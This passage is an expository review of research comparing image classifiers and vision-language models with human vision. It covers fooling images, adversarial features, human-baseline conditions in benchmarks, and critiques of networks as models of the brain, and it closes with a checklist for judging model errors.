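In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated new patterns rather than altering photographs. The patterns resembled no familiar object, but networks labelled them with great confidence. Crossed red lines were labelled a "baseball", for example, and some patterns of coloured static a "robin" or a "centipede". The researchers described some of these images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

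Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's labels. Participants saw 48 of the patterns, each with the network's label and a label taken from another pattern. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, participants could choose from all 48 labels for every pattern, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

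That last figure is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that guessing produces an average of one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. If everyone chose at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% (26% + 37%/2) would count as agreeing. On average, the real participants chose the network's label for only 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected from guessing.

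Agreement also depended on which labels people could choose from. The network labelled one pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered people this label alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit an orange curve. When the alternatives for ten patterns were similarly plausible, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The researchers also generated their own static-like images. Networks labelled these confidently, but people chose the same labels no more often than expected by chance.

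People can often identify a colour or curve that may have influenced the network, so its labels for these patterns are not completely arbitrary. But people need a list of labels to do this, and a few good alternatives are enough to mislead them. The network, by contrast, was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

However, a confident label of "bagel" doesn't show that the network would treat the pattern as a bagel in any other way. Zhou and Firestone compare the patterns with a cloud that looks like a dog. A person can say that the cloud resembles a dog without being one, but a classifier has to divide a total probability of one among its labels.

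### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained errors like the invisible ostrich by suggesting that photographs contain patterns that are too faint for people to notice but do help to predict the label. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after someone changes each picture in the most damaging way allowed.

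| Invented feature | Average of y × f(x) | Most that a tiny change can subtract | Average after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Faint pattern in the pixels | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer the ears. The faint pattern predicts the label better, but an attacker can reverse it.

To test the idea, the researchers made tiny changes to photographs so that a network mislabeled each one, then relabeled the photographs with the network's wrong answers. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs, nearly all of which looked mislabeled to people, and it did well when tested on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned about cats from the invisible changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

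This is the strongest evidence against the claim that such errors are meaningless. But a pattern can predict a label for the wrong reasons, as the metal token in the chest X-rays did. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns linked to features people recognise from those that are only artefacts of a dataset. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use predictive patterns and instead exploit blind spots in a particular network.

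All these experiments involve naming an object or a digit. They show that classifiers use different cues from people, but they don't show whether a system using those cues could work out why a man is sitting beside an empty bed.

### How the human score depends on the test

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much the conditions of a test affect human scores. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. In the main online study, 100 people answered them under four conditions:

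| Time to look at the picture | Question shown only afterwards | Question shown before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

The difference of 14 percentage points is enough to change whether some models outscore people. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who glimpsed the picture before reading the question, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and took their time. Few published comparisons give enough detail for readers to judge this. Of 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human score, and only one stated a time limit.

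People can do better than they did even in the best condition. One of the ten benchmarks asks about small details in large photographs. Its creators reported human accuracy of 99%, but participants in this experiment reached only 61%, probably because they could not zoom in. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong in the best condition. It would be wrong to conclude that those people lacked the concepts needed to answer, and the same caution should apply when a model misses a detail in a picture that was shrunk before the model received it.

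Models missed different questions from people, and often from one another. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they saw the question first and had unlimited time, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. So on these benchmarks, almost no question that is easy for people is hard for all the strong models. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%. However, only four to nine people answered each question under each condition, so the results for single questions are uncertain.

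Kang and colleagues recommend giving people the question first and letting them look for as long as they want, since this is closest to how researchers test models. When an answer depends on fine detail, people should also be able to zoom in.

### Questions that people find easy

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual order by checking that people could answer each question before testing models on it. Each question had to be clear, have one correct answer, and be answerable from the picture but not from the text alone. Three adults who had not seen any model's answer then had to solve it independently within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. If any of them got it wrong, the researchers revised the question, dropped it, or had someone else check that the mistake was an isolated slip.

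GPT-6-Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. In one picture, a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. Four leading models each said in all three attempts that it was looking at the viewer. A similar mistake about a person could lead a model to misunderstand a scene, because where people look often shows what they want or fear.

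These scores don't measure everyday error rates, because the researchers also removed questions that models already answered well. Suppose a model can solve 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions, or 95%. If the researchers removed 9,000 of those 9,500, the model would score 50% on the remaining 1,000. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used to choose them.

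Some of the questions may also be harder than the procedure suggests. One asks how many rings in a picture exactly match the colour of a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Counting them within 60 seconds means finding almost two a second, even though the rules were supposed to exclude long counts.

Little of the benchmark concerns scene meaning. About 71% of its questions concern text, shapes or charts, and only ten concern actions and interactions, of which Qwen-3.8-Max solved nine. Leading models mistook a hidden panda for a cat, a tiger or a fox, and GestaltBench measures this kind of error more thoroughly.

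### Two clocks

If unusual errors are weak evidence that a network differs from people, similar scores are also weak evidence that it works like them. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument against the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. Its supporters point out that networks classify photographs very accurately, predict which pictures people get wrong, and predict brain activity better than other models.

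Bowers and colleagues reply that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one, although the two work in entirely different ways. In photographs, shape, colour and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which feature each relies on, researchers must vary one and keep the others the same.

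Bowers and colleagues object in particular to Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, because it averages over variations in the images. Suppose that one network matches people's answers at 0.9 for photographs and 0.3 for line drawings, while another scores 0.6 for both. Both average 0.6, but only the second matches people equally well when colour and texture are removed. Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost no findings from psychological experiments on vision.

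One reply is that the alternative models, which psychologists have developed, cannot identify objects in ordinary photographs, as Bowers and colleagues acknowledge. A network produces an answer for any picture, so researchers can test it in far more situations and learn from its failures.

Another reply is that "deep networks" is too broad a category to reject as a whole. On the visual anagrams, for example, two networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy got very different scores. A failure by VGG-19 counts against VGG-19 and similar networks, but a differently trained network may pass the same test.

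These replies defend research with networks better than they defend the claim that a high average score shows a network works like the brain. Bowers and colleagues are right that it doesn't show this, and the controlled experiments they demand are compatible with using networks as models. But a network that processed pictures quite differently from a brain could still work out that the woman in the doorway is going home, just as the digital clock also tells the right time.

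### When an error is evidence of missing understanding

Before treating an error as a sign that a model doesn't understand a scene, a study should include:

1. **Human answers under stated conditions.** Several people who were not involved in choosing the picture should agree on what is happening, with the same question and enough time to look.
2. **A check that the model had the information.** The picture must be sharp enough when it reaches the model, and the model must be free to give the right answer.
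3. **Separate questions about the visible facts.** If a model does not detect the woman in the doorway, its mistake about the man's grief may be one of perception.
4. **A minimal pair.** The model should describe both versions of the scene, so that a likely guess cannot pass for understanding.
5. **Repeated attempts and different wordings.** An error that disappears when someone rephrases the question is weak evidence of a missing ability.
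6. **More than one current model.** Otherwise the conclusion applies only to the model that made the error.
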